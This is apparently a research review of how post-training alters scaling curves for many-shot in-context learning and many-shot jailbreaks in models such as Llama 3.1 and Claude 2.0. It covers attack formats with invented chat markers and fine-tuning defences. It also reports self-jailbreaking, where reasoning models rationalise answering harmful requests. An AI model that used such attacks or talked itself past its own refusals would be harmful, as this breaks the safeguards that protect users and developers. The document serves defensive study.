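### Favouring one source out of five

Nobody knows the true prior of any character in a commercial model, so it is hard to check what a change in the fitted numbers means. Arora and colleagues had more control with small models, which they trained equally on five artificial sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. One source represented the approved character, and the other four represented the characters that post-training is supposed to suppress.

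In the Bayesian law, fine-tuning might change either the prior or the probability that the model gives to a source's own symbols once it has inferred that source. If that probability is low, the model has partly lost the ability to reproduce the source's behaviour, and no number of examples will restore it.

The team first fine-tuned on the approved source alone, using seven amounts of data that ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining set. With small amounts, most of the change was in the prior. The five sources kept similar prior weights up to some amount of fine-tuning, beyond which nearly all of the weight suddenly shifted to the approved source. With larger amounts, the model's knowledge of the other four sources also deteriorated.

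Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their prior shifted. The models had between 3 and 16 layers, excluding two smaller ones that could not learn from examples. All were pretrained with the same amount of computation, so the 3-layer model was trained on 27 passes through the data and the 16-layer model on only 5. The same fine-tuning set was therefore a much smaller addition relative to what the 3-layer model had already seen, yet its prior shifted sooner. If this carried over to commercial models, a fixed amount of post-training would suppress unwanted characters less as models grew.

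In the next experiment, the team used DPO. Each training pair contained a preferred sample from the approved source and a rejected sample from one of the other four. The doses were a tenth of those in the first experiment, but DPO altered more of what the models had learned. It lowered the probability of the correct symbols for all five sources, including the approved one. This is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards a wide gap between the preferred and rejected samples even if both become less likely.

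Fine-tuning also made the curves harder to fit with a formula. The table gives each formula's typical error when fitted to the whole curve, as a percentage of the average probability.

| Formula | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 2.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

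In the DPO experiment, the errors grew as training progressed, which Arora and colleagues attribute to a change in the shape of the curve. Some of the increase may arise because the errors are measured as a percentage of the average probability. Fine-tuning makes the disfavoured sources less likely, so the same absolute error becomes a larger percentage. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues describe a second group of models, which had equal numbers of training steps instead of equal computation. After DPO, the average error for this group was more than 27,000 times the average probability, probably because DPO had driven some of the probabilities almost to zero.

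On this evidence, the claim about intercepts holds for light supervised fine-tuning but fails for heavy fine-tuning and for DPO. However, the toy version of DPO was much cruder than the real procedure. Its pairs had no prompts, and the preferred and rejected samples came from separate sources. In real preference data, both answers usually respond to the same request and may differ only in tone or in one mistake, so training is less likely to damage everything the model has learned about a character.

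### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared a real base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its instruction-tuned version on six test sets: two of multiple-choice reasoning, three of personality questions, and one that they built from the harmful requests in HarmBench. They filled the context window with demonstrations, recorded the probability of the right continuation after each one, and discarded the last tenth of the window, where many models deteriorate. They then fitted the Bayesian law to both versions.

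On the HarmBench requests and the personality questions, the instruct version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviour than the base model. Its posterior still rose with the number of demonstrations until it levelled off near certainty, as the base model's did. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but leaves the knowledge of each task intact. They suggest that this may be because developers use little computation for instruction tuning compared with pretraining, which would make it similar to the toy experiments that used little fine-tuning.

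The formula guarantees that both posteriors level off near certainty, so seeing them do so is weaker evidence than it seems. The fitting procedure requires an answer to be more probable under its own character than under the alternative, so enough demonstrations will overcome any prior above zero. The data do show that the instruct model reached near certainty within its context window.

More surprisingly, the raw probabilities show that the instruct version generally learned better from demonstrations than the base version, except on HarmBench. Three of the other five test sets were the personality questions, so instruction tuning seems to have made at least some unpleasant characters less likely initially but easier to adopt fully once the demonstrations had established them. Part of the difference may be that the base model performed worse as prompts got long, which would lower its curve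 for reasons unrelated to character.

Instruction-tuned models show the same advantage on a harmless task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested how well language models detect advertising for illegal goods and services. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all classified posts more accurately than their base versions. The comparison used only one number of examples, so it can't show whether the tuned models learned more from the examples or were already better at the task. Either way, there is no sign that instruction tuning makes models generally less able to use demonstrations.

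The comparison uses only one pair of models, too few to establish a general rule, and treats all of Llama's post-training as a single step. Olmo 3's developers have released checkpoints from the separate stages, so researchers could fit the same curve after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. If DPO behaves in large models as it did in the toy ones, the change in the curve's shape should appear after DPO.

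### A fine-tuning run that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned all of its layers for one pass over about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which the final answer broke the pattern, either by refusing a harmful request or by replying politely after a series of insults. The model learned only from that final answer. The insult attacks contained 8 to 65 demonstrations, and the harmful-request attacks contained 8 to 49. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to protect the model's normal abilities.

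Half of the attacks used the standard markers for user and assistant. The other half put the whole fake dialogue inside the user's message, with invented markers like those an attacker might use if a company stripped out the real ones. These examples may have taught the model that a dialogue quoted by the user isn't a record of its own behaviour.

The researchers then measured the NLL of inappropriate answers after 0 to 48 demonstrations, with 100 test questions at each count. Two of the four test sets, the insults and the first set of harmful requests, came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data, while the other two came from collections not used in fine-tuning.

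In the table below, the slope is the change in NLL per token each time the number of demonstrations doubles, with its confidence interval in brackets. The slopes come from straight lines fitted to the NLL itself, not its logarithm, so they are not estimates of α and are not on the same scale as the slopes given earlier for this model.

| Test set | Markers | Intercept before | Intercept after | Slope before | Slope after |
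| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful 1 | Standard | 1.07 | 1.25 | −0.056 (−0.059, −0.053) | −0.029 (−0.034, −0.023) |
| Harmful 2 | Standard | 1.48 | 1.43 | −0.032 (−0.036, −0.028) | +0.036 (0.032, 0.040) |
| Harmful 3 | Standard | 1.54 | 1.43 | −0.036 (−0.039, −0.033) | +0.006 (0.004, 0.008) |
| Insults | Standard | 2.10 | 2.26 | −0.057 (−0.062, −0.052) | +0.003 (−0.001, 0.007) |
| Harmful 1 | Invented | 1.12 | 1.26 | −0.046 (−0.049, −0.044) | −0.033 (−0.036, −0.030) |
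| Harmful 2 | Invented | 1.51 | 1.63 | −0.011 (−0.015, −0.008) | +0.010 (0.007, 0.012) |
| Harmful 3 | Invented | 1.54 | 1.51 | −0.025 (−0.029, −0.021) | +0.003 (0.000, 0.006) |
| Insults | Invented | 2.31 | 2.32 | −0.062 (−0.067, −0.058) | +0.027 (0.020, 0.034) |

Every slope flattened, and six of the eight ended at zero or above. On the second set of harmful requests, a longer attack made the harmful answer less likely. The intercepts moved much less, and with standard markers they fell slightly on the two unfamiliar sets. This pattern is almost the reverse of what Anil and colleagues found.

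Changes of a few tenths per token add up over a whole answer. After 48 insulting demonstrations, the NLL on the fitted lines is about 1.8 per token before fine-tuning and 2.3 after it. Over a 50-token insult, the difference adds up to 25, which makes that particular insult about 70 billion times less likely after fine-tuning.

The model's behaviour changed accordingly. Two other language models judged its answers to the longest attacks, which had 28 demonstrations for the third harmful set and 48 for the rest. Averaged over both judges, the share of appropriate answers with standard markers rose from 55% to 98% on the first harmful set, from 71% to 99% on the second and from about 79% to 96% on the third. On insults it rose from under 4% to over 98%.

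### Whether this is a counterexample

Within the range tested, fine-tuning changed something other than the intercept, C. If it had raised only C, each doubling of the demonstrations would have removed the same fraction of a larger amount, and the slopes would have become steeper. Instead, they flattened on all four test sets. The straight-line fits can't show whether the exponent or the floor changed, because a higher floor with a smaller C would also flatten the line. Ackerman and Panickssery describe their result as a change in the exponent, which is more specific than their fits allow. Either change would be the kind of defence Anil's team were looking for.

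The effect of longer attacks is much less clear, because the fine-tuning used up to 65 demonstrations and the tests stopped at 48, within the lengths seen in training. Anil's team trained on 10 or fewer and tested on up to 30. If models learn to resist attacks of familiar lengths, this difference alone may explain some of the disagreement.

A flat line over 48 demonstrations could also come from a very low prior on the unwanted character. Under the two-character law, if the prior odds are one in a million and each demonstration multiplies them by 1.2, the unwanted character has a probability of 0.6% after 48 demonstrations, and the model's answers have hardly changed. The probability passes one half at 76 demonstrations and reaches 99% at 100. Someone who stopped measuring at 48 could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped learning from the demonstrations.

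Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn downwards in longer prompts. They consider this unlikely because Anil's team saw no change of slope across hundreds of demonstrations. But Anil's team tested models without this kind of fine-tuning, whose curves were already falling. Ackerman and Panickssery limited their 2025 tests to 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a longer test is feasible.

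On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed clearly negative. The researchers estimate that this model starts to give harmful answers to those requests when the NLL falls to about 1.0 per token. The fine-tuned version would reach that level at around 2⁸, or 256, demonstrations. That number is very uncertain, and the two ends of the confidence interval for the slope give about 160 and about 1,900.

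The threshold is also doubtful. With invented markers, the original model's fitted NLL falls to about 0.86 after 48 demonstrations of this set, well below 1.0, but 99% of its answers were appropriate. With standard markers and 4 demonstrations, its NLL was higher, about 0.96, and it gave inappropriate answers slightly more often. The relation between the likelihood of one fixed text and the model's behaviour therefore depends on the format, and fine-tuning may well change that relation too.

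A lower prior can't explain the rising slopes. It can delay the effect of demonstrations, but it can't make further demonstrations of bad behaviour reduce the probability of more bad behaviour. The increase on the second harmful set is well outside the margin of error, and the fine-tuning didn't use that set. The model seems to have learned to treat a long run of misbehaviour as a cue to refuse.

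### Whether harmless in-context learning survived

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the fine-tuning had also harmed useful in-context learning, as Anil's team had feared, by using a task that the model could only learn from examples. Each example paired a string of sixteen ones and zeros with a matching string of the words "even" and "odd", without any instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. The related number puzzles in the training data may have helped.

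Fine-tuning also left most other abilities intact. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and still refused the dangerous ones. But after long, friendly conversations, both judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. The fine-tuned replies had fewer lists and explanations, so the training had removed some of the style the model had learned from human feedback.

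None of these tests involved a harmless character. A parity puzzle shows that a model can still learn an arbitrary rule, but not whether 48 demonstrations could still make it play someone who is bored by music. The fine-tuning may have blocked only insults and harmful answers, or it may have made the model less likely to leave its default character for any other. Asking the model Bigelow and colleagues' yes/no questions before and after the fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities.

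### Reweighted characters or changed evidence

On one reading, post-training only changes how likely each character is, and a prompt with enough demonstrations can still bring out anything the model learned in pretraining. The Claude 2.0 experiments, the light fine-tuning of toy models and the Llama comparison all fit this reading. On the other reading, enough of the right training changes how a model uses the evidence in its prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery's results are the best support for this, and the toy DPO experiment adds some.

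The quantity of training doesn't explain the disagreement, since about 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens make no more than 33 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Anil's team used in their targeted fine-tuning. The kind of training probably matters more. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the examples with invented markers, and report that without them the resistance did not extend beyond the training set. The longer attacks in their training data could also explain the difference, as could their model, which was small and may be easier to change. Separating these causes would take runs that vary one at a time.

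The Bayesian account can fit both readings if post-training changes the likelihoods as well as the prior. In the two-character law, each demonstration adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds, where q is the probability of that demonstration if the default assistant is speaking. Normally q is tiny for an insult, because the default assistant doesn't insult people. But if the model learns that attackers often write dialogues full of insults, and that the default assistant then answers normally, a series of insults becomes nearly as likely with the default assistant as with a rude one. The ratio p/q then approaches 1, and the demonstrations stop counting as evidence. If such dialogues come before a normal answer more often than before a rude one, the ratio drops below 1 and the slope reverses.

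An experiment in the appendix of the 2025 paper fits this explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model to predict some of the fake assistant's answers as well as the real answer at the end, which should raise q directly. This flattened the slopes very well. They abandoned the method because the model might also have been learning to behave badly, although its own answers still looked good.

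The researchers also added vectors to the model's activations to mark whether the user or the assistant was speaking. At low strengths the vectors had no effect on the attacks, and at higher strengths they disrupted both the attacks and normal learning from the prompt. Fine-tuning the model together with the vectors never reliably worked better than fine-tuning alone.

Reweighting is still the better-supported explanation of what companies' ordinary post-training does, though the evidence comes mostly from Claude 2.0 and a single Llama model. The finding applies to fine-tuning on typical training data and may not hold for other kinds. A developer who includes many-shot attacks in post-training, as Ackerman and Panickssery recommend, could produce a model whose slope is flat for those attacks and normal for everything else. A curve fitted to harmful requests would then be of little use for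 predicting how readily the model takes on other characters.

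## Reasoning models: how to measure the curve and what is known

The curves so far come from models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, which can change the answer. It may write that the earlier answers came from someone who dislikes music and then answer as that person would, or it may write that the user is testing it. No published study appears to have fitted the curve to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one open model, so the evidence on how reasoning training affects the curve is indirect.

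### A sum over reasoning traces

For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer depends on which trace comes first:

P(answer) = Σ P(trace)·P(answer given trace)

The sum is over every trace the model could write, of which a single run produces only one. One prompt also can no longer provide measurements at 128 shot counts, because the model would have to reason afresh before each answer.

Suppose the prompt contains some demonstrations of the character who is bored by music (the figures here are invented). In 90% of traces the model settles on answering as the usual assistant, and then gives Yes a probability of 0.1%. In the other 10% it settles on continuing the character, and gives Yes a probability of 95%. The overall probability of Yes is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.6% (an NLL of 2.3), and almost all of that probability comes from the traces that continue the character.

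The correct method is to average the probabilities over traces and then take the logarithm. Averaging the NLLs of the individual traces would instead give 6.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2%.

### Sampling, emptying or fixing the trace

The most faithful workaround is to sample many traces, which measures the model as people actually use it. Researchers can count how often the model ends up at Yes, or average the probability of Yes after each trace. Rare answers require many runs. At a probability of 0.25%, counting takes about 4,400 runs for each shot count to bring the standard error down to 30% of the probability itself. Averaging takes fewer runs if most traces lead to similar probabilities, but it helps little when a few unusual traces account for nearly all of the probability of Yes.

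A method that needs less compute is to force an empty trace by inserting the markers that open and close the reasoning with nothing between them. The model then answers immediately, and researchers can compute the NLL exactly as they would for an instruction-tuned model. This measures what training did to the model's immediate response, but misses anything the model would have worked out by reasoning. An empty trace may also be unlike anything the model was trained on, unless the developers built in a mode without reasoning.

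Researchers can also insert the same written trace at every shot count and score the answer that follows. This measures how the demonstrations affect the last step with the reasoning held fixed. The result depends heavily on the trace, since in the example one kind gives 0.1% and the other 95%, and neither is close to 9.6%. A trace that already states its conclusion could make the curve flat. Fixed traces are probably most useful alongside sampling. If the sampled curve rises but the curve for traces written without demonstrations stays flat, the demonstrations affect the answer by changing the reasoning.

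### Demonstrations without reasoning

Demonstrations usually contain a question and an answer but no reasoning trace. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning modes of three open models, and sometimes presents a person's survey answers as earlier chat turns without traces. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also omits the model's own reasoning from the record of earlier trials.

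Whether leaving reasoning out of the demonstrations matters depends on the chat format. Many formats delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so bare answers look like any other conversation. If the format keeps earlier reasoning, bare answers seem to come from an assistant that doesn't reason. The model might then give them less weight, or stop reasoning too.

Adding reasoning traces to the demonstrations causes a different problem, because the traces are also evidence. A trace that mentions being bored by music reveals more about the speaker than a bare "No", so the evidence rate γ would rise even if the model were no more responsive. Reasoning and non-reasoning models may also differ in how well they use traces. On harmless reasoning tasks, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that many demonstrations with written-out reasoning gave unstable results in non-reasoning models and helped mainly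 reasoning-oriented ones.

The placement of the demonstrations can also matter. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's reasoning models, eight examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice, then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers. The rate was 53–58%, depending on the layout, when the examples were written out as text in the prompt. It was 4.8% on the same questions when the examples were in genuine earlier assistant turns, and rose to 52% only when the user also told the model to continue the pattern. The missing reasoning might be part of the explanation, but the experiments weren't designed to test that.

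### What reasoning training might change

If reasoning training only strengthens the default character, the intercept C should rise and the exponent α should stay the same, as happened in Claude 2.0's ordinary post-training. On the log-odds scale, b would become more negative and each demonstration would have the same effect as before.

Reasoning training might instead teach the model to examine the demonstrations and discount them. For example, fifty rude answers in a row could look like an attempt at manipulation. This discounting should lower γ. If it happens in the trace, the drop should appear in sampled answers and largely disappear when the trace is empty.

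A third possibility is that reasoning training improves in-context learning in general, which would raise α and reduce the number of demonstrations needed to bring out the character. With C = 6 and no floor, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number needed for a probability of one half from 75 to about 37.

A stronger default and a lower evidence rate are hard to tell apart by sampling. In the earlier example with a crossover at 36 demonstrations, lowering γ from 1 to two thirds would delay the crossover to 81, just as lowering b from −6 to −9 did. Before the crossover, the two altered models differ most with no demonstrations, where sampling is also least precise. There, the model with the lower b would answer Yes about once in 8,000 runs, and the one with the lower γ about once in 400.

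Reinforcement learning could also raise the intercept without making the default character harder to displace. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, trained small transformers to predict labels, then continued the training with a reward for correct predictions. The reward made the log-odds eight to ten times larger but did not change the implied prior. If reasoning training multiplied b and γ by the same factor, the initial NLL would rise steeply, but the crossover N* would not move, because it depends only on the ratio of b to γ and on s.

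### Many-shot prompts and reasoning models

In the most direct test, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*) ran many-shot attacks on the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview and measured success by sampling. They varied the length of the attack and the amount of reasoning. In the main tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked block of text containing many examples with wrong answers, such as 42 every time or the correct result multiplied by seven.

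Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. With the seven-times pattern, more reasoning helped the attack at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the pattern.

These results fit the idea that a reasoning model discounts demonstrations, but the prompt had told the model to ignore them. Persona experiments contain no such instruction, and they test whether a model adopts a character rather than a pattern of wrong sums. On harmful requests, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% on a reworded set, and more reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous requests, for which it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules. They did not fit a law to the results, and they compared different amounts of reasoning in the same models,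 so their results don't show what reasoning training changed.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows what share of the model's coherent answers to the test questions were misaligned.

| Demonstrations | After reckless financial advice | After false beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
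| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

The trend in the financial column is the opposite of what every many-shot law in use predicts. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts, which suggests that the model had begun to treat the examples as a warning sign, much like the Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned. It may also be that many examples of bad advice, all about money, suggest a character who is reckless only about money, while the test questions were mostly about other things. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples, so they can't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effects of their content or the length of the prompt.

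Other models gave few or no misaligned answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in a smaller test, though with at most 32 answers per condition, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Qwen3-32B gave none after 64 demonstrations. After 128, with its reasoning switched off, 0.8% of its answers were misaligned for financial advice and 9.6% for dangerous sports advice, but the sports figure was almost as high (7.7%) when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. Nobody tested Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning on the same number of demonstrations, which would have been more informative.

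### Checkpoints from one family

Li and colleagues come closest to a stage-by-stage comparison. They tested the OLMo 3 base model and the checkpoints after each stage of training for its Instruct and Think versions, along with a third series built on Llama 3.1. The models saw histories of numbered inputs whose labels followed a simple rule, with a few exceptions. Each history had two matched versions, and a richer rule explained the exceptions in only one of them. The researchers measured how far a model's predictions moved between the two versions, as a share of the shift an ideal Bayesian would make.

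With three odd inputs, the models made between 9% and 43% of the ideal shift. An ideal learner would have made more than 80% of it, even if it gave the richer rule a prior of only 0.5%. No stage of post-training changed the shape of the response, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed none of the measures of prediction. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that this last stage mostly kept the direction of DPO's effects on how models use context. If demonstrations of a character work the same way, most of any change in γ or α should come before the final stage. But Li and colleagues measured these predictions without letting the models reason, and the task had no characters.

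In a separate test, the models had to decide whether switching to the richer rule was worth a stated price. When the prompt gave the expected gain as a number, three models that reasoned first weighed it against the price almost as the ideal learner would. Most models that answered at once ignored the price. When the models had to infer the gain from the examples, only Qwen 3 8B finished reasoning within the limit, and it was hardly better at judging when to switch. Reasoning helped the models use a fact stated in the prompt much more than it helped them infer one from examples. That may be why reasoning worked so well in OpenAI's mathematical tests, where the prompt specified which text to ignore.

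There is also little evidence that reasoning models are better at in-context learning in general. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 models zero to five worked examples before problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. One example was best or nearly best for most model sizes, and further examples rarely helped. However, the competition has only 30 problems, and a curve from zero to five examples is very short.

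*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports NLLs for base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in a psychology experiment, so a model predicts each choice after seeing that person's earlier ones, which serve as demonstrations. Compared with their base models, instruction-tuned models predicted the choices worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations and reasoning models by 0.14. The researchers scored the transcripts without having the models reason first, and averaged over all the choices in a session. Reasoning models might predict worse from the start or learn less from each choice, and the session average doesn't distinguish between these. Plotting the NLL by position in the session would help separate them, although people also change their behaviour as a session goes on.

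The evidence on the intercept points the other way for at least one character, the speaker who complies with any request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested safety-trained models before and after further training on harmless mathematics or code reasoning. With no demonstrations, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%. In one of these models, the internal activations had also shifted towards what Yong and Bach describe as a more compliant persona. So reasoning training doesn't always strengthen the default character. Their tests didn't measure γ or α, and a model that has become more willing to help isn't necessarily more likely to play someone rude or bored by music.

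In 20–60% of the harmful answers, the trace contained a sentence that gave a reason not to refuse, for instance by assuming the user was a security professional. An empty trace would hide this part of the change. The effect was also easy to reverse. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of one 7-billion-parameter model brought its refusal rate above 95%. Whether reasoning training raises or lowers the intercept may therefore depend mostly on what else developers include in the training data.

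## Whether fitted exponents and intercepts can be compared between models

To show that instruction tuning raised C and left α unchanged, researchers have to fit a law to two models and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if C and α mean the same thing in both models. The choice of formula, the wording of the scored answers, the prompt format and the mix of questions can all change the fitted numbers even if the model takes on a character just as readily. Most of these problems can be at least partly fixed.

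### Several formulas fit the same curve

Arora and colleagues fitted four laws to curves from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error, as a percentage of the average probability, was 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.8% for the simple power law. Most differences were not statistically significant.

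About two-thirds of that error comes from one test set, the HarmBench requests. On the personality questions, the errors for the four Llama models averaged 2.1% for the bounded and logistic laws, 2.4% for the Bayesian law and 2.8% for the simple power law. The simple power law had the largest error of the four laws on nine of the twelve curves, probably because it can't level off at low counts. These curves are some evidence against the simple power law, but they barely distinguish the other three.

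Prediction is a harder test than fitting. In the toy models, the Bayesian law predicted best when the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve, but its lead did not last. The table gives the average error on the rest of each curve.

| Share of curve fitted | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
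| 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

A close fit did not guarantee good predictions either. A version of the Bayesian law with about twice as many parameters fitted whole curves slightly better than the standard version did, but its predictions from the first 5% of a curve had an error of 18%.

Conclusions about what training changed can depend on which law is fitted. Suppose two models both follow log-odds = b + √n, with b = −6 in the first and b = −12 in the second (invented figures), so demonstrations raise the log-odds by the same amount in both. A straight line fitted to each model's NLL on logarithmic axes, at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 demonstrations, gives an exponent of 0.77 for the first model and 0.22 for the second. Someone using the log-odds law would conclude that only the starting preference differed, while someone using the power law would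 conclude that the second model learned much more slowly from the demonstrations.

A plot of this example would show that neither straight line fits well, but a table of exponents would not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking at where a fitted curve misses the data as well as at the exponent. A pattern in the misses suggests that the formula is wrong. The text also recommends testing the curve on data points that were not used to fit it.

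If several formulas pass, choosing between them requires another kind of evidence. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI systems learn from experience, compared several S-curves that fit almost equally well and chose one for the mechanism it implied. The log-odds law of Bigelow and colleagues has some evidence of this kind, because steering moved the curves the way a change in b should. Until there is more such evidence, a difference between two models is more believable if it appears when several laws are fitted.

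### How the floor distorts the exponent

Suppose the NLL of an insulting paragraph follows 40·n^(−0.5) + 100, so that it falls from 140 with one demonstration to 105 with 64. Someone who assumes that the floor, K, is zero and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes will get an exponent of about 0.07 instead of 0.5. The line is never off by more than 4%, so it could easily pass for a good fit in noisy data. But it predicts an NLL of 97 at 128 demonstrations, which is below the true floor of 100.

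Post-training could change the model's writing style, making the exact words of the insult less likely and adding 50 to the floor. The NLL would then fall from 190 to 155 over the same range, and the apparent exponent would drop to about 0.05. The model would seem to learn almost a third more slowly, even though the part of the curve that reflects learning, 40·n^(−0.5), had not changed.

This problem is much smaller for one-token yes/no answers, which leave no room for style, so the floor can be close to zero. Fitting 6·n^(−0.5) + 0.1 in the same way gives an exponent of 0.47, close to the true 0.5. The floor can still be large if the probability of the character's answer never gets close to 1. In one of Arora and colleagues' narcissism fits, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B levels off at a probability of 62%, which corresponds to an NLL of 0.47.

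Researchers can also score only a few words of a longer answer. For HarmBench, Arora and colleagues measured the probability of "Here is how", the phrase they had put at the start of every demonstrated answer. This removes most of the variation in style, but a model can learn to copy an opening phrase without taking on a character.

The more general remedy is to fit K along with C and α. This removes the bias, but very different combinations of the three parameters can then fit the same data. The curves below differ from the middle one by no more than 1 at every doubling from 1 to 64 demonstrations.

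| | 43·n^(−0.4) + 96 | 40·n^(−0.5) + 100 | 38·n^(−0.6) + 102.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLL with 1 demonstration | 139.0 | 140.0 | 140.5 |
| NLL with 8 | 114.7 | 114.1 | 113.4 |
| NLL with 64 | 104.1 | 105.0 | 105.6 |
| Demonstrations needed for an NLL of 103 | 94 | 178 | about 1,360 |

If the measurements were uncertain by 1 in either direction, we could not tell whether the exponent was 0.4 or 0.6. The finding that ordinary post-training did not change K depends on separating K from C in this kind of data.

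Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in the laws developers use to predict how a model's loss falls with more training. Those laws are also power laws plus a floor. On one synthetic data set, two fits came within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error, but their predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold.

The fitting program can add to the uncertainty. On four real data sets, the standard procedure stopped at a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Arora and colleagues had similar trouble and changed optimisation methods after the first gave noisy results and clearly poor fits for some laws.

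Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the near-optimal fits. A simpler check is the bootstrap, which refits the law to many random resamples of the data. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used 1,500 resamples to get error bars and to see which parameters rose and fell together. For demonstration curves, researchers should resample whole prompts or questions, because a single prompt supplies an NLL at every shot count. Those points are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the error bars too small.

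### Confidence and temperature

Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident without changing how it ranks answers. The effect is like lowering the temperature, the number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, every log-odds value doubles, so an answer's log-odds might go from −6 to −12, and its NLL from about 6 to about 12. The intercept would double even though the character ranked no lower than before.

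Anil and colleagues tested whether extra confidence could explain the rise in the intercept during reinforcement learning. They measured Claude 2.0's NLLs on the insult questions at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. If training had only sharpened the model's probabilities, a higher temperature should have undone most of the rise. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the curve by much less than training had raised it, so extra confidence explains at most a small part of the rise on these questions.

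The check is less informative for the personality questions, where temperature can also change the exponent. Once a model assigns nearly all its probability to the character's answer, the NLL is almost equal to the odds against that answer. Doubling the log-odds squares those odds, so an NLL that was falling as n^(−0.5) would fall as n^(−1). The personality curves extend well into this region. Reinforcement learning that makes a model more confident could therefore raise its exponent there without making it more responsive to demonstrations.

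One remedy is to estimate each model's temperature on harmless questions and correct for it before comparing curves. Another is to compare crossover counts on yes/no questions, because changing the temperature leaves log-odds of zero at zero.

### Chat formats and long prompts

A base model has no chat format, so no prompt is equally familiar to it and to its instruction-tuned version. With chat markers, the base model has to infer their meaning from context, while plain "Question" and "Answer" labels take the instruction-tuned model outside the format in which it learned its default character. Anil and colleagues found that unfamiliar labels seemed to make many-shot jailbreaking more effective, possibly because they took the model outside that format. A plain format could therefore hide part of the effect of post-training.

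Changing the labels can move the intercept and sometimes the slope, so researchers should measure both models in both formats. If the difference between formats is as large as the difference between models, the comparison shows little about post-training.

A separate problem is that a model may get worse as the prompt grows, which can make its curve stop falling and look as if it has reached its floor. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B deteriorated in this way in Arora and colleagues' tests, which may be why its fitted curve for narcissism levels off at 62%, while the instruction-tuned version's reaches 99.5%.

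That difference makes the other fitted numbers hard to compare. The efficiency coefficient, which scales the number of demonstrations in the Bayesian law, is 0.109 for the base model on the narcissism questions and 0.026 for the instruction-tuned one. But how much a model learns from each demonstration also depends on how often the character gives that answer, because an answer it almost always gives is stronger evidence. If we assume that the alternative character gives the opposite answer equally often, each demonstration adds about 0.05 to the base model's log-odds and 0.14 to the instruction-tuned model's. Under that assumption, the instruction-tuned model learns more from each demonstration despite its smaller coefficient.

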